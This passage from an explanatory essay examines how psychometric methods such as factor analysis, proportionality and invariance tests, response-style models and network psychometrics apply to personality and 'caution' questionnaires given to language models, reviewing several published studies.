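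Not everyone accepts the reply. Stern and Eva discuss Gebharter's argument that causal Bayesian networks, a standard mathematical framework for reasoning about causes, support Kim. But if Kim's argument works, it also counts against temperature being a cause, and a researcher might be satisfied if caution is as much a cause as temperature.

Some patterns make better causes than others. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* uses total cholesterol as an example of a bad cause. The total combines HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which raises the risk. Two people can have the same total in different mixtures and face quite different risks, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect on risk. A larger or better-controlled experiment wouldn't help, because the problem is the variable itself. Caution in a language model would have the same problem if one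 way of raising it mostly produced more warnings and another mostly produced more refusals.

### Tests for a candidate

Suppose a researcher proposes some direction, state or set of weights as the carrier of caution. Four things should then be true:

- One change to the candidate moves all four items and also behaviour.
- The candidate varies by itself in ordinary use.
- Removing it removes the effect.
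- Wording cues don't explain the effect.

The four items are all statements about the model itself, so a change that affected only how the model describes itself would raise its scores on all of them. The researcher therefore also needs to test its behaviour, for example by having the altered model tidy a folder of files and checking whether it asks before deleting any.

A candidate trait must vary without intervention, because a researcher can push activations to values they never otherwise reach. A sedative makes people slow, but it doesn't explain why some people are ordinarily slower than others. Similarly, adding a large multiple of some direction may make a model cautious even if that direction has nothing to do with why one model is more cautious than another. The researcher should measure the candidate in unaltered models, or in one model under ordinary prompts, and check that it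 differs where the scores differ.

A researcher can remove a candidate by holding it at its average value for every prompt. If a prompt that used to raise the four answers still raises them, it does so through another part of the network. This test can mislead in both directions. A network may have several mechanisms for the same thing, so the prompt may still raise the answers without a component that normally contributes to them. A crude change may also damage the model so badly that its answers become random, which removes every sign of caution too. The researcher should therefore check that the model can still do unrelated work, such as arithmetic.

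Items on caution tend to share a vocabulary of warnings, risks and harm, so a direction might track only whether the text is about safety. It might instead just raise agreement with whatever statement comes next. Reworded and reverse-keyed items help rule out both possibilities, as do tasks that never mention caution. For example, a careful answer to a question about cleaning a bathroom would include a warning not to mix bleach with ammonia.

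Experiments like these are worth running only if they can fail. Sühr and colleagues recall the early enthusiasm for saliency maps, pictures that mark which parts of an image a network supposedly relied on. The maps looked convincing, but networks with random weights produced similar ones. A comparable check on a caution direction is to add a random direction of the same size. If that raises the four answers about as much, the original result is little evidence that the caution direction has a specific effect.

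### The proportionality test

*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) gives a more precise version of the requirement that one change should move all the items. It distinguishes two claims that psychologists often treat as one. The basic claim is that the reflective equations fit the answers. The structural claim adds that anything that affects the items does so only through the trait, and that the items have no effects of their own. Data can support the basic claim and still contradict the structural one, even though nobody can observe the trait.

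If an intervention raises the trait by some amount d and touches nothing else, dividing the shift in any item by that item's loading gives d, whichever item one picks. Here are two imaginary interventions on the caution test, with shifts in standard deviations:

| Item | Loading | Shift, intervention P | Shift ÷ loading | Shift, intervention Q | Shift ÷ loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
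| Decline | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Unsure | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ask | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

P passes, and it has the same effect as a rise in caution of half a standard deviation. Q fails because Warn and Ask move as if caution had risen, while Decline and Unsure hardly move. The system prompt about warnings and deletions might well produce this pattern. Q still raises the average of the four answers by 0.175, so a researcher who looked only at the average would report a modest gain in caution.

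An intervention like Q can also change the loadings. If many developers trained their language models on Warn and Ask alone, these two items would correlate more strongly among later language models, and a one-trait statistical model that fitted last year's language models might not fit the later ones.

If the structural claim is true, the same proportions must hold for any variable, not just interventions. The variable can affect the trait, result from it or merely correlate with it, and there is no need to control for confounders. For example, if a researcher sorted language models by whether they asked before deleting files, the differences between the two groups on the four items should be proportional to the loadings.

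VanderWeele and Vansteelandt tested the structural claim on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which has five items and does well on statistical checks that it measures one thing. They used data from 12,135 participants in the Health and Retirement Study and looked at deaths within four years. In an earlier analysis of the study, agreement with four of the items was associated with a lower risk of dying, with risk ratios between 0.72 and 0.85. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the ratio was 0.98, which is practically no difference. They rejected the structural claim with a p-value of about 1 in 100 billion. They conclude that no single quantity called life satisfaction underlies all five items and accounts for their relation to mortality, but they don't conclude that the scale is useless.

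The test depends on the equation being linear, so that the same rise in the trait moves an item equally far wherever the item starts. A five-point scale breaks this assumption at the top, because a language model that already answers 5 on Warn can't go higher. An intervention that worked purely through caution would then fail the test. The loadings must also be right for the respondents in question, and loadings from a comparison of many models need not hold for one model under many prompts. The usual way of estimating loadings assumes that the errors of different items are unrelated, so two items with nearly the same wording could produce a false rejection.

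For this reason VanderWeele and Vansteelandt add a version that needs no loadings but at least three conditions, such as an unaltered model, a new system prompt and further training. If only one trait is involved, the shifts must keep the same proportions in every condition. This version can miss a failure that the other one detects. If a researcher applied Q at double strength, the shifts would be 0.80, 0.10, 0.00 and 0.50, in the same proportions as before. Q would pass, although those proportions don't match the loadings. Comparing different kinds of intervention is safer.

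The measured shift also varies by chance. If repeated answers to an item scatter by one standard deviation, 200 fresh conversations in each condition give the shift a standard error of 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish 0.05 from 0.35 but not 0.30 from 0.35. Distinguishing 0.30 from 0.35 takes about 5,000 conversations per condition, which are fairly inexpensive to run with a language model.

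Passing the test is some evidence for a single trait, but as with the equal products of correlations, that trait could be a habit of choosing the high end of the scale. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt would want the proportions to hold across many treatments and outcomes before anyone relied on the total score. Until then, they recommend analysing the items one at a time, a practice other researchers often criticise.

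## What patterns in questionnaire answers show

Most research on personality in language models involves no intervention of this kind. Researchers give a model a questionnaire, calculate how the answers to different items correlate, and ask whether the pattern resembles the one psychologists find in people. Their main tool is factor analysis, a family of methods for inferring a few latent variables, called factors, that could have produced the correlations.

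### What a good fit can establish

The check on the four caution items, where a single common cause required three equal products, is a small case of factor analysis. Real questionnaires usually have dozens of items and several factors. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher estimates how strongly every item loads on every factor and looks at which items group together. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher fixes the grouping beforehand, for instance by letting the extraversion items load only on an extraversion factor, and checks how closely the equations reproduce the observed correlations. Researchers summarise the match with fit indices, and commonly want a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06.

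A poor fit is evidence against the proposed factors, but a good fit is much weaker evidence for a trait, because a habit of choosing the high end of the scale could produce the same correlations as a trait such as caution.

Psychologists call the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content acquiescence, which is one kind of response style. Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, can also be a common cause of answers to different questions. A language model trained to be a pleasant assistant may agree both that it is kind and that it adds warnings because both answers make it look good. Answers can also be correlated because the questions share wording.

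The most common measure of agreement among items, Cronbach's alpha, can't separate these causes either. It depends only on the number of items, k, and their average correlation, r:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation r between the four caution items is 0.42, so alpha is 1.68 / 2.26, or 0.74. This is above the usual threshold of 0.7, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same value. Ten items with the same average correlation would reach 0.88, even though the individual items would be no better.

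In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 thirteen survey statements about product recommendations in online shopping, covering their usefulness, their ease of use and the intention to buy. They looked for convergent validity, meaning that measures of the same thing correlate, and discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different things are clearly distinct. They report that the models generally met the criteria, although Llama 2 fell short on convergent validity.

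But all thirteen statements are positive, so a habit of agreeing would raise the scores on all of them. The four on ease of use also all begin with "It is easy to", and a model that answers similar sentences similarly would tend to pass both checks. To create variation, Li and colleagues started each conversation with a randomly chosen question and a random answer to it, then asked the other questions in the same conversation. The random answer could influence every later one. On the causal theory, this is a poor basis for saying that the scores measure an attitude to recommendations, because the variation in the scores started with a random number.

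### Measurement invariance

A researcher who wants to compare language models with people needs more than a good fit in each group. The items must also relate to the latent variable in the same way in both. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, define this condition in a simplified form of Meredith's 1993 definition. Let W be the trait, X the answers and v the group, and let F be the distribution function, which gives the probability that the answers are no higher than some given values. The test is measurement invariant if

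F(x | w, v) = F(x | w) for all x, w and v.

In other words, once we know a respondent's trait value, learning which group the respondent belongs to doesn't change our prediction of the answers.

Suppose Warn has an intercept of 3.5 among people and 4.1 among language models, because developers train models to add warnings to almost everything. A person and a model with the same, average level of caution would then have expected answers of 3.5 and 4.1, so comparing their scores would make the model look more cautious. Different loadings cause a different error. If the loading were 0.8 among people and 0.2 among models, the same difference in caution would shift the answer four times as much in people.

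Psychometricians usually test for invariance in steps, and each step adds a constraint:

- Configural invariance: the same items belong to the same factors in both groups.
- Metric invariance: the loadings are also equal.
- Scalar invariance: the intercepts are also equal, which a comparison of average scores requires.
- Invariant uniqueness: the variances of the errors are also equal.

Testing whether the loadings are equal makes sense only if the factor model fits each group separately. Passing the test doesn't show what the latent variable is. The result would be the same if people and language models shared a habit of agreeing that affected the items equally in both. A failure is ambiguous because invariance is defined only for groups that have the trait. Language models may lack the trait, or the items may measure it differently in them.

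Digital twins offer a favourable case for invariance because the language model imitates particular people. To make a twin, a researcher puts one person's characteristics and earlier answers in the context and asks the model to answer new questions as that person would. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) compared twins' answers to Big Five inventories with those of the people they imitate. It used a network version of the invariance test, which groups closely linked items. Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the expected five groups with every kind of prompt, gpt-oss-120b with four kinds, and Qwen 3.5 Plus with only one.

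No comparison between people and twins reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings, often higher among the twins. These are loadings in a network, not in the reflective equation, but they also show that the structure was similar while the links differed in strength.

Gemma recovered the five groups even with the prompts that Zhang and Ma call task-only, which apparently contained no information about the person. Differences between the people can hardly explain the structure there. More likely, the model has learned from its training text which statements about personality go together, and it may produce part of the human pattern from the wording of the items alone.

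### Prompted biographies

Serapio-García and colleagues report the most favourable results for personality tests. They gave each of their 18 models two Big Five inventories, with 300 and 44 items, and eleven tests of related attributes such as mood, aggression and creativity. They used the same 1,250 prompt combinations for every test, so they could correlate a model's scores across tests. They call a trait validly measured only if the answers pass all their checks of reliability and validity. These checks are statistical, so a model's answers can pass them even if the two conditions of the causal theory are not met.

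Models trained to follow instructions did far better than base models, which had learned only to predict text. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, scores for the same trait on the two inventories correlated at 0.82 on average in the instruction-trained version and at 0.00 in the base version. GPT-4o and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B had the highest average, 0.90. Alpha was in the mid to high 0.90s for the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM but ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 for its base version. Some correlations with other tests also resembled those in people. In Flan-PaLM 540B, for example, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement.

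The high alphas are hard to explain by acquiescence. In the 300-item inventory, between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. A respondent that agrees with everything scores high on about half the items and low on the rest, which lowers alpha. The biographies must therefore have affected the answers through the content of the items.

Social desirability remains a possible cause, since a cheerful-sounding biography could lead to flattering answers on all five traits. Scores for different traits did correlate, and the reported figures imply an average absolute correlation of about 0.39 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 1,250 combinations are also a smaller sample than they seem, because they contain only 50 biographies, each with 25 variations in the phrasing of the question and the response scale.

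Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the 60-item BFI-2 with 100 biographies from the same project, one of which described a vegan who practises yoga and works in marketing. In human samples, the items for each trait load on their own component, and the reverse-keyed items load with the opposite sign. None of the three models showed this pattern, though GPT-4 came closest, with some separation between forward and reversed items.

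The alphas for the same data looked good, at 0.70 to 0.94, but the confirmatory analysis with all five factors showed poor fit, with a CFI of only 0.53 to 0.58 for GPT-4 and about 0.3 for Llama 2. The fit for people was also poor, with a CFI of 0.71 on a different Big Five questionnaire. When Sühr and colleagues fitted one factor to one trait at a time, the CFI for GPT-4 was 0.74 to 0.78, nearly the same as the 0.79 for people.

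The results for people and language models diverged when each trait was modeled in more detail, with three sub-factors. The CFI rose to 0.90 for people and fell to between 0.50 and 0.55 for GPT-4. Adding an acquiescence factor brought the human fit to about the accepted level, but the calculation produced no solution for any language model. A hundred biographies is a small sample for an analysis of 60 items, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the failure to find the human pattern in any of the three language models is harder to dismiss.

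Both groups used biographies, so prompting with personas can't by itself explain why they disagree. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the longer inventory may fit better, or that Google's PaLM models may be better at imitating a range of people. The groups also analyzed the data differently. The main results of Serapio-García and colleagues concern total scores, while Sühr and colleagues looked at individual items. The 300-item inventory has 60 items per trait, enough for the peculiarities of single items to average out in the totals. Two total scores can correlate at 0.90 even if the items behind them don't form the factors that the theory predicts.

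The peer-reviewed version of the first study, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, it also covers 18 models and, like the preprint, claims that researchers can measure and change a chatbot's synthetic personality.

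The evidence for the second claim comes from prompting models to show a trait at a chosen level, which the researchers call shaping. They wrote prompts from 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", and added qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely" to specify nine levels of each trait. In eleven of twelve models, the average rank correlation between the prompted level and the resulting score was at least 0.80. Between the lowest and highest levels, Flan-PaLM 540B's scores moved by 3.67 points out of a possible 4, and those of the small Mistral 7B Instruct by 0.78. Scores for the other traits mostly changed little, although conscientiousness and neuroticism also shifted when the prompt targeted a different trait. Prompts that set all five traits at once worked less well.

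The result shows that larger models can play a described character consistently across hundreds of items. It is weaker evidence for a trait, because telling a model that it is extremely talkative nearly dictates its answers to questions about talking. The researchers report shifts in whole trait scores, which don't show whether individual items moved in proportion to their loadings.

They also had four models write social media posts under the same prompts and used software to estimate personality from the text. The estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. But the prompts caused both the answers and the posts, so the correlation doesn't show that a score predicts what a model writes without such prompts.

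### Repeated answers from one model

Other researchers rely on randomness instead of biographies. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models, choosing the temperature at random each time, and compared them with the answers of 365 people in the UK. They used the HEXACO-60, a 60-item personality questionnaire, and a 42-item test of dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. The dark traits test was published in December 2021, after the training data of two of the models ended.

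GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out factor analysis. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the answers on dark traits had too little in common to justify looking for factors. On the HEXACO-60, the human data fitted the expected structure only moderately, with a CFI of 0.75. The analysis of GPT-3.5 produced correlations between factors above 1, which are impossible, and the analysis of GPT-4 found no solution. In the exploratory analysis, the first factor for both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items from different traits, a pattern that would result from answering by the direction of the statement rather than from personality.

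Peereboom and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage, which might look like a safety problem to a researcher who saw only the total scores. But its scores on all four dark traits correlated positively with honesty and humility, at 0.40 or 0.41, whereas in people the correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.57. Four nearly equal correlations with the opposite sign from those in people suggest that one influence shifted all the answers in the same direction.

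The title of Peereboom and colleagues' paper refers to the worry that researchers may be studying traits that don't exist. Their design can't show whether the traits exist, because repeated answers from one model contain no differences in a lasting trait for factor analysis to find. They acknowledge that their analysis assumes a model is comparable to a population, and that this may be wrong. The study still gives good reason not to treat the variation between runs as if it came from 400 different people.

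### Agreeing and looking good

Treating each language model as one respondent avoids this problem, and it allows a direct test for response habits. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models the 300-item inventory and a battery of tests of risk preference, with no persona and each item in a fresh conversation. They compared them with 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 for risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, their equation, with its separate term for a response habit, is:

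- forward item = trait + habit + error
- reverse-keyed item = 6 − trait + habit + error

Suppose one model gives an average answer of 4 to forward caution items and 2 to reversed ones such as "I leave risks out of my advice". Its trait value is the midpoint of 3 plus half the difference between the averages, which gives 4. Its habit is half their sum, minus 3, which gives 0. A second model averages 4 on both kinds of item, so its trait value is 3 and its habit is +1. On a questionnaire with only forward items, the two models would score the same.

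Respondents' differences in the trait move the two averages in opposite directions, while their differences in the habit move them in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between the averages, the habit's share of the combined variance is (1 + ρ) / 2. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among people, a share of 9%, and +0.68 among language models, a share of 84%. Across the five traits, the habit's share was between 9% and 16% among people and between 81% and 90% among language models.

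This habit also accounts for most of the apparent reliability. Across 29 scales and tasks, the average correlation between items fell as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95 between the two. On instruments with few or no reversed items, language models had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61 and alphas from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was about zero. Choices between gambles followed the same pattern, with "always choose option B" instead of "always agree". The relation held in all ten combinations of settings that Meyer and colleagues checked, including running conversations and reversed response scales.

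The cause of the effect is unknown. Training models to please users can't be the only cause, because some models lean towards disagreement. Misreading "not" isn't the only cause either, because leaving out reversed items with a negation hardly changed the results.

The equation cannot distinguish social desirability from a trait. A model that always gives the flattering answer will agree that it is kind and disagree that it is cruel, and the equation counts this as a trait because the answers go in opposite directions on the two kinds of item. Some of the 10% to 19% of variance that remains for traits could therefore reflect social desirability. The shares also describe only differences between models. If most developers train towards a similar character, the models will differ little in their traits, and even a moderate answering habit will account for most of the differences. The finding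 is therefore compatible with all the models having the same strong tendencies.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for a common pattern across a wider range of tests. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from personality and empathy to anxiety and values, one item per request. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, weighting the items according to the main pattern in that questionnaire's answers. They then ran a principal component analysis on the resulting table of 50 models by 45 scores to find the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance.

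The first component explained 47.1% of the variance in the 45 questionnaire scores, compared with roughly 8% for random numbers in a table of that size. The second component explained 12.0%. Each score represents the dominant pattern in one questionnaire's answers, not an official trait score or the answer to an individual item. Scores from 32 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with the first component above 0.50 in absolute value, although their subjects have little in common.

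To find out what the component reflects, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology interns, who didn't know the hypothesis, rate 300 of the items. Models at the high end of the component tended to agree with statements about feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experience, and to disagree with socially desirable statements. Both associations held when the analysis included all six rated properties, with a weight of −0.41 for desirability and 0.23 for inner experience. The researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical human would, which made them disagree less with one another on some items. A score based on those items correlated at 0.86 with the component, as one would expect if models differ in how readily they claim experiences as their own.

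The ratings explain only 22.1% of the differences between items in how they relate to the component, so most of the pattern is still unexplained. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, may account for part of it, because the main analysis has no separate term for it. If nearly all models agree with flattering statements, a model that agrees with everything differs from the rest mainly on the unflattering ones. The component would then be associated with undesirable answers even if no model tended towards undesirable behaviour. Either way, a high score on an anxiety questionnaire is poor evidence that a model is anxious, since the same models also score differently on mindfulness, empathy and the need for firm answers.

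### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what differed between the respondents and from whether the items pointed in both directions.

| Study | What differed between respondents | Items in both directions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | Biography and phrasing, within one model | Yes, about half reversed | Reliable scores, and two inventories agree |
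| Sühr and colleagues, 2023 | Biography, within one model | Yes | Human factors not recovered |
| Peereboom and colleagues | Chance and temperature, within one model | Yes | No interpretable factors |
| Li and colleagues | A random first answer, within one model | No | Validity criteria mostly met |
| Zhang and Ma | Data about real people, within one model | Yes | Five groups often recovered, with unequal loadings |
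| Meyer and colleagues | The models themselves | From none to half reversed | Habit accounts for 81–90% of variance |
| Plisiecki and colleagues | The models themselves | Mixed | One component with 47.1% of variance |

Serapio-García and colleagues and Meyer and colleagues offer the clearest comparison because both used the 300-item inventory. In the first study, forward and reversed items agreed well when one capable model answered under many biographies. In the second, the two kinds of item mostly disagreed when 56 models answered as themselves. These results can both be right, because a biography gives a model a character to answer from. Without one, little in the context may determine whether the model likes parties, so its habits with the response scale matter more. A high alpha under biographies is therefore evidence that the model can keep to a described character, but it doesn't support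 reading the model's unprompted score as a trait.

Some results on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and PaLM do not hold for newer models. Sühr and colleagues measured agreement bias as the average score on forward items minus the average on recoded reversed items, so a respondent who always strongly agrees scores 4. People averaged close to 0, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. Meyer and colleagues tested ten proprietary models in April and May 2026, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, and found less bias than in open models. The proprietary models' bias matched the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large for openness and extraversion. Among the open models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, size alone did little to reduce the bias.

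The most recent models also still vary widely on the component that Plisiecki and colleagues found. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, −10.34, while GPT-5.4, from the same developer, scored 1.42. Recent models imitate the structure of human personality better than earlier ones, as the digital twins show, but their loadings still differ from human loadings.

It is still unclear whether the strongest models differ from one another mainly in traits or in habits, because ten models are too few to tell. With ten respondents, an observed correlation of 0.6 between forward and reversed items has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, so trait and habit could contribute equally.

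## Network models, in which the items influence one another

On the network account, answers can go together without a hidden common cause such as a trait or a habit of agreeing. *Dimensions of normal personality as networks in search of equilibrium* (Cramer et al., 2012) applies this account to personality. On the usual view, extraversion makes a person agree with both "I like people" and "I like to go to parties". On the network view, people who like company go to parties, meet more people there, and come to enjoy company more, and extraversion is a cluster of habits, feelings and beliefs that sustain one another in this way.

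*An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues, 2018) describes the items in a network model as parts of the trait. Liking parties is part of extraversion and isn't caused by it. The causal theory of validity requires the attribute to produce the scores. Liking parties may well make a person agree with "I like to go to parties", so the item can be a valid test of liking parties. But on this account the total score isn't a valid test of extraversion, because no single thing called extraversion acts on the answers.

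Guyon, Falissard and Kop (2017), in *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology*, object that network theorists describe a trait in two incompatible ways, sometimes as the network itself and sometimes as a stable state the network settles into, as when symptoms keep one another going and a depression persists. A diagram of the links doesn't measure such a state. Guyon and colleagues conclude that psychologists still need latent variables to represent it, and that the network and latent variable approaches complement each other.

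### How separate abilities can look like one

The idea began in research on intelligence. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general factor, g. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, propose that abilities help one another grow. Better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. They call this mutualism and borrow the equation from models of how species in an ecosystem affect each other's numbers:

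growth of xᵢ = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ × (sum over the other abilities j of Mᵢⱼxⱼ) / Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is its speed of growth, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, which depends on things like the speed of nerve cells. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

xᵢ = Kᵢ + (sum over the other abilities j of Mᵢⱼxⱼ)

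so each ability ends at its own limit plus a contribution from every other ability.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every limit independently, with an average of 3, and set every M to 0.05. The average ability ends near 12, since 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a model with one common factor fitted well, although the simulation contained no such factor. The equations make each ability proportional to its own limit plus a fifth of the sum of all 16 limits. All of a person's abilities share that sum, so they correlate across people. When they instead removed the links and let the limits correlate at 0.5, as in the usual explanation by g, the results looked almost the same.

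The sum of the limits differs from g because people with equal scores need not have anything in common. One simulated person may score high on every test because of an excellent memory, and another because of strong language skills.

Researchers have not settled whether human intelligence develops this way. If abilities start out unrelated and become linked as children grow, the general factor should get stronger during childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90 and found a weak rise in the factor's strength up to about age 10, but differences in the number of subtests between age groups could account for most or all of it. The paper interprets this as a failure to confirm mutualism, but reports important limitations of the test.

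### Estimating the links

Psychologists usually estimate a network from partial correlations. The partial correlation between two items is the correlation that remains when all the other items are held constant. If the answers are normally distributed, a partial correlation of zero means that the two items are independent given the rest, so the network has no link between them (*Generalized Network Psychometrics*, 2016).

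Marsman and colleagues illustrate missing links with symptoms of depression and anxiety. In their diagram, chronic worrying isn't directly linked to depressed mood, but both are linked to sleep problems. Worrying then affects mood only by disturbing sleep, and among people who sleep equally badly, knowing how much someone worries doesn't help predict their mood.

For the four caution items, start with Warn and Decline, which correlate at 0.56. Unsure correlates with them at 0.48 and 0.42. Holding Unsure constant gives

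(0.56 − 0.48 × 0.42) / √((1 − 0.48²)(1 − 0.42²)) = 0.45

and holding Ask constant as well lowers this to 0.40. In practice a researcher gets all the partial correlations at once by inverting the table of correlations. For the four items, they are:

| | Decline | Unsure | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Decline | | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Unsure | | | 0.10 |

When a single trait produces all the correlations and the items do not influence one another, the network still has a link between every pair of items. Holding the trait constant would remove these links, but the researcher can hold only the other items constant, and they measure the trait imperfectly. A larger set of items measures the trait better, so the links weaken. If n items all correlate at r, each link is a partial correlation of r / (1 + (n − 2)r), so 16 items that correlate at 0.5 have links of only about 0.06.

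Researchers often add a penalty for complexity, called regularization, which sets weak links to exactly zero. *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks* (2016) describes it as choosing a network and estimating its links in one step. Regularization or something similar is necessary when a long questionnaire is given to few respondents. With 56 language models and 300 items, for example, the table of correlations has no inverse, from which the links would normally be calculated.

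But the penalty can also mislead. With 56 language models, a partial correlation of 0.10 has a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.36, so the penalty would probably remove the link between Unsure and Ask. The diagram would then show these two items affecting each other only through other items, although one trait produced all the data.

### Why a good fit cannot decide

A complete network of four items has six links, one for each of the six correlations, so it can reproduce any set of correlations. A single common cause has only four loadings, so it fits only some of them. When the three products of correlations are equal, both models fit perfectly, and the match mildly favours the common cause because that model could more easily have failed to fit. The support is only mild because mutualism with equal links also predicts equal products.

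Data can rule out a single common cause for some networks. Suppose four items form a ring, with links from Warn to Decline, Decline to Unsure, Unsure to Ask, and Ask back to Warn, each with a partial correlation of 0.3. Neighbours then correlate at about 0.37 and opposite items at about 0.22. The four items can be split into two pairs in three ways, and a single common cause would make the product of the two pairs' correlations the same for each split. Here two of the products are 0.134 and the other is 0.048, so one common cause can't explain the answers. Van der Maas and colleagues mention a ring as an example of a network that no factor model matches exactly.

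For items with only two possible answers, mathematicians have proved an exact equivalence. The usual network for such items is the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, begin with a version in which all links are equally strong. Code each answer xᵢ as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and let s be the sum of the answers. The probability of a set of answers is proportional to

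exp(sum of μᵢxᵢ + σs²)

where μᵢ is how readily respondents say yes to item i and σ is the strength of the links. The term s² ties the answers together, because it is largest when they all agree. A standard integral replaces it:

exp(σs²) = (1/√π) ∫ exp(2√σ·sθ − θ²) dθ

Inside the integral, s is no longer squared, so for any fixed θ the expression is a product with one factor for each item. The answers are therefore independent given θ, which is the local independence of the reflective account, with θ as the trait. Kruis and Maris show that the result is the Rasch model, provided θ has a particular distribution across respondents. The two models then give the same probability to every possible set of answers, so no amount of questionnaire data could distinguish them.

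If the links differ in strength, the equivalent model with hidden causes may need several traits instead of one. Questionnaire data can therefore be evidence against a single trait, as in the ring, but they can't rule out hidden causes.

Kruis and Maris describe another way the same probabilities can arise, in which the answers are unrelated but the researcher sees only cases that passed a filter favouring agreement. Developers could act as such a filter for language models. If they scrapped candidates that were cautious in some ways but not others, such as a model that adds warnings everywhere but declines nothing, the four caution items would correlate among the released models even if training had set each habit separately.

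In *The Limited Utility of Network Models*, a reply to Cramer and colleagues first published in 2012, Schimmack and Gere (2019) argue that network analysis is only descriptive and can't test causal hypotheses. They also object that it omits influences from outside the network, such as dispositions. They prefer structural equation models, a family that includes the reflective model. The equivalence supports their point about causal hypotheses, but it also weakens their recommendation, since fitting a structural equation model to the same answers doesn't establish the causes it assumes either.

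The estimated strengths of the links depend on choices that have nothing to do with the respondents. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) notes that coding "no" as 0 instead of −1 changes an Ising model's estimates and the dynamics it implies, although each version can be converted into the other.

### What a link could be in a language model

When a researcher asks a language model each caution item in a fresh conversation, with any memory of earlier conversations switched off, the answer to Warn can't affect the answer to Decline. The links in a network drawn from such answers therefore can't represent one answer influencing another, however well the network fits.

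When a model answers a questionnaire in a single conversation, each answer can influence only the answers that come after it. The loops that, on Cramer and colleagues' account, make a trait last therefore can't form in a single pass through the items. They could form in a longer conversation that keeps returning to the same subjects. A model that has declined one unclear request might then decline the next more readily, and settle into the kind of stable state that Guyon and colleagues discuss.

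By changing how they give the test, researchers can check whether answers agree because earlier ones influence later ones or because they share a cause:

| Change | If earlier answers influence later ones | If the answers share a cause in the weights or the fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each item in a fresh conversation | Correlations weaken or disappear | Correlations remain |
| Shuffle the order of the items | An answer depends on which items came before it | Order makes little difference |
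| Replace the earlier answers | Later answers follow the replacements | Later answers stay the same |

Replacing answers is the strongest test, because the researcher can choose the replacement at random and keep everything else in the conversation the same. For example, the researcher could set the Warn answer to 1 in a random half of the conversations and to 5 in the rest, then compare the Ask answers. Shuffling the items is weaker but still useful. If the order never changes, two neighbouring items may seem linked simply because one always follows the other.

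Sandhan and colleagues ran a test of this kind by replacing every earlier answer with the neutral option C. This showed that earlier answers affect later ones, but it is poor evidence for a network of personality items, because a model that merely repeated the most recent letter would have behaved the same way.

A better version would reverse the response scale partway through, so that repeating the same letter would no longer repeat the same meaning. It would also include items unrelated to caution. If replacing the answer to Warn shifts answers about poetry as much as answers about deleting files, the model is copying a response pattern.

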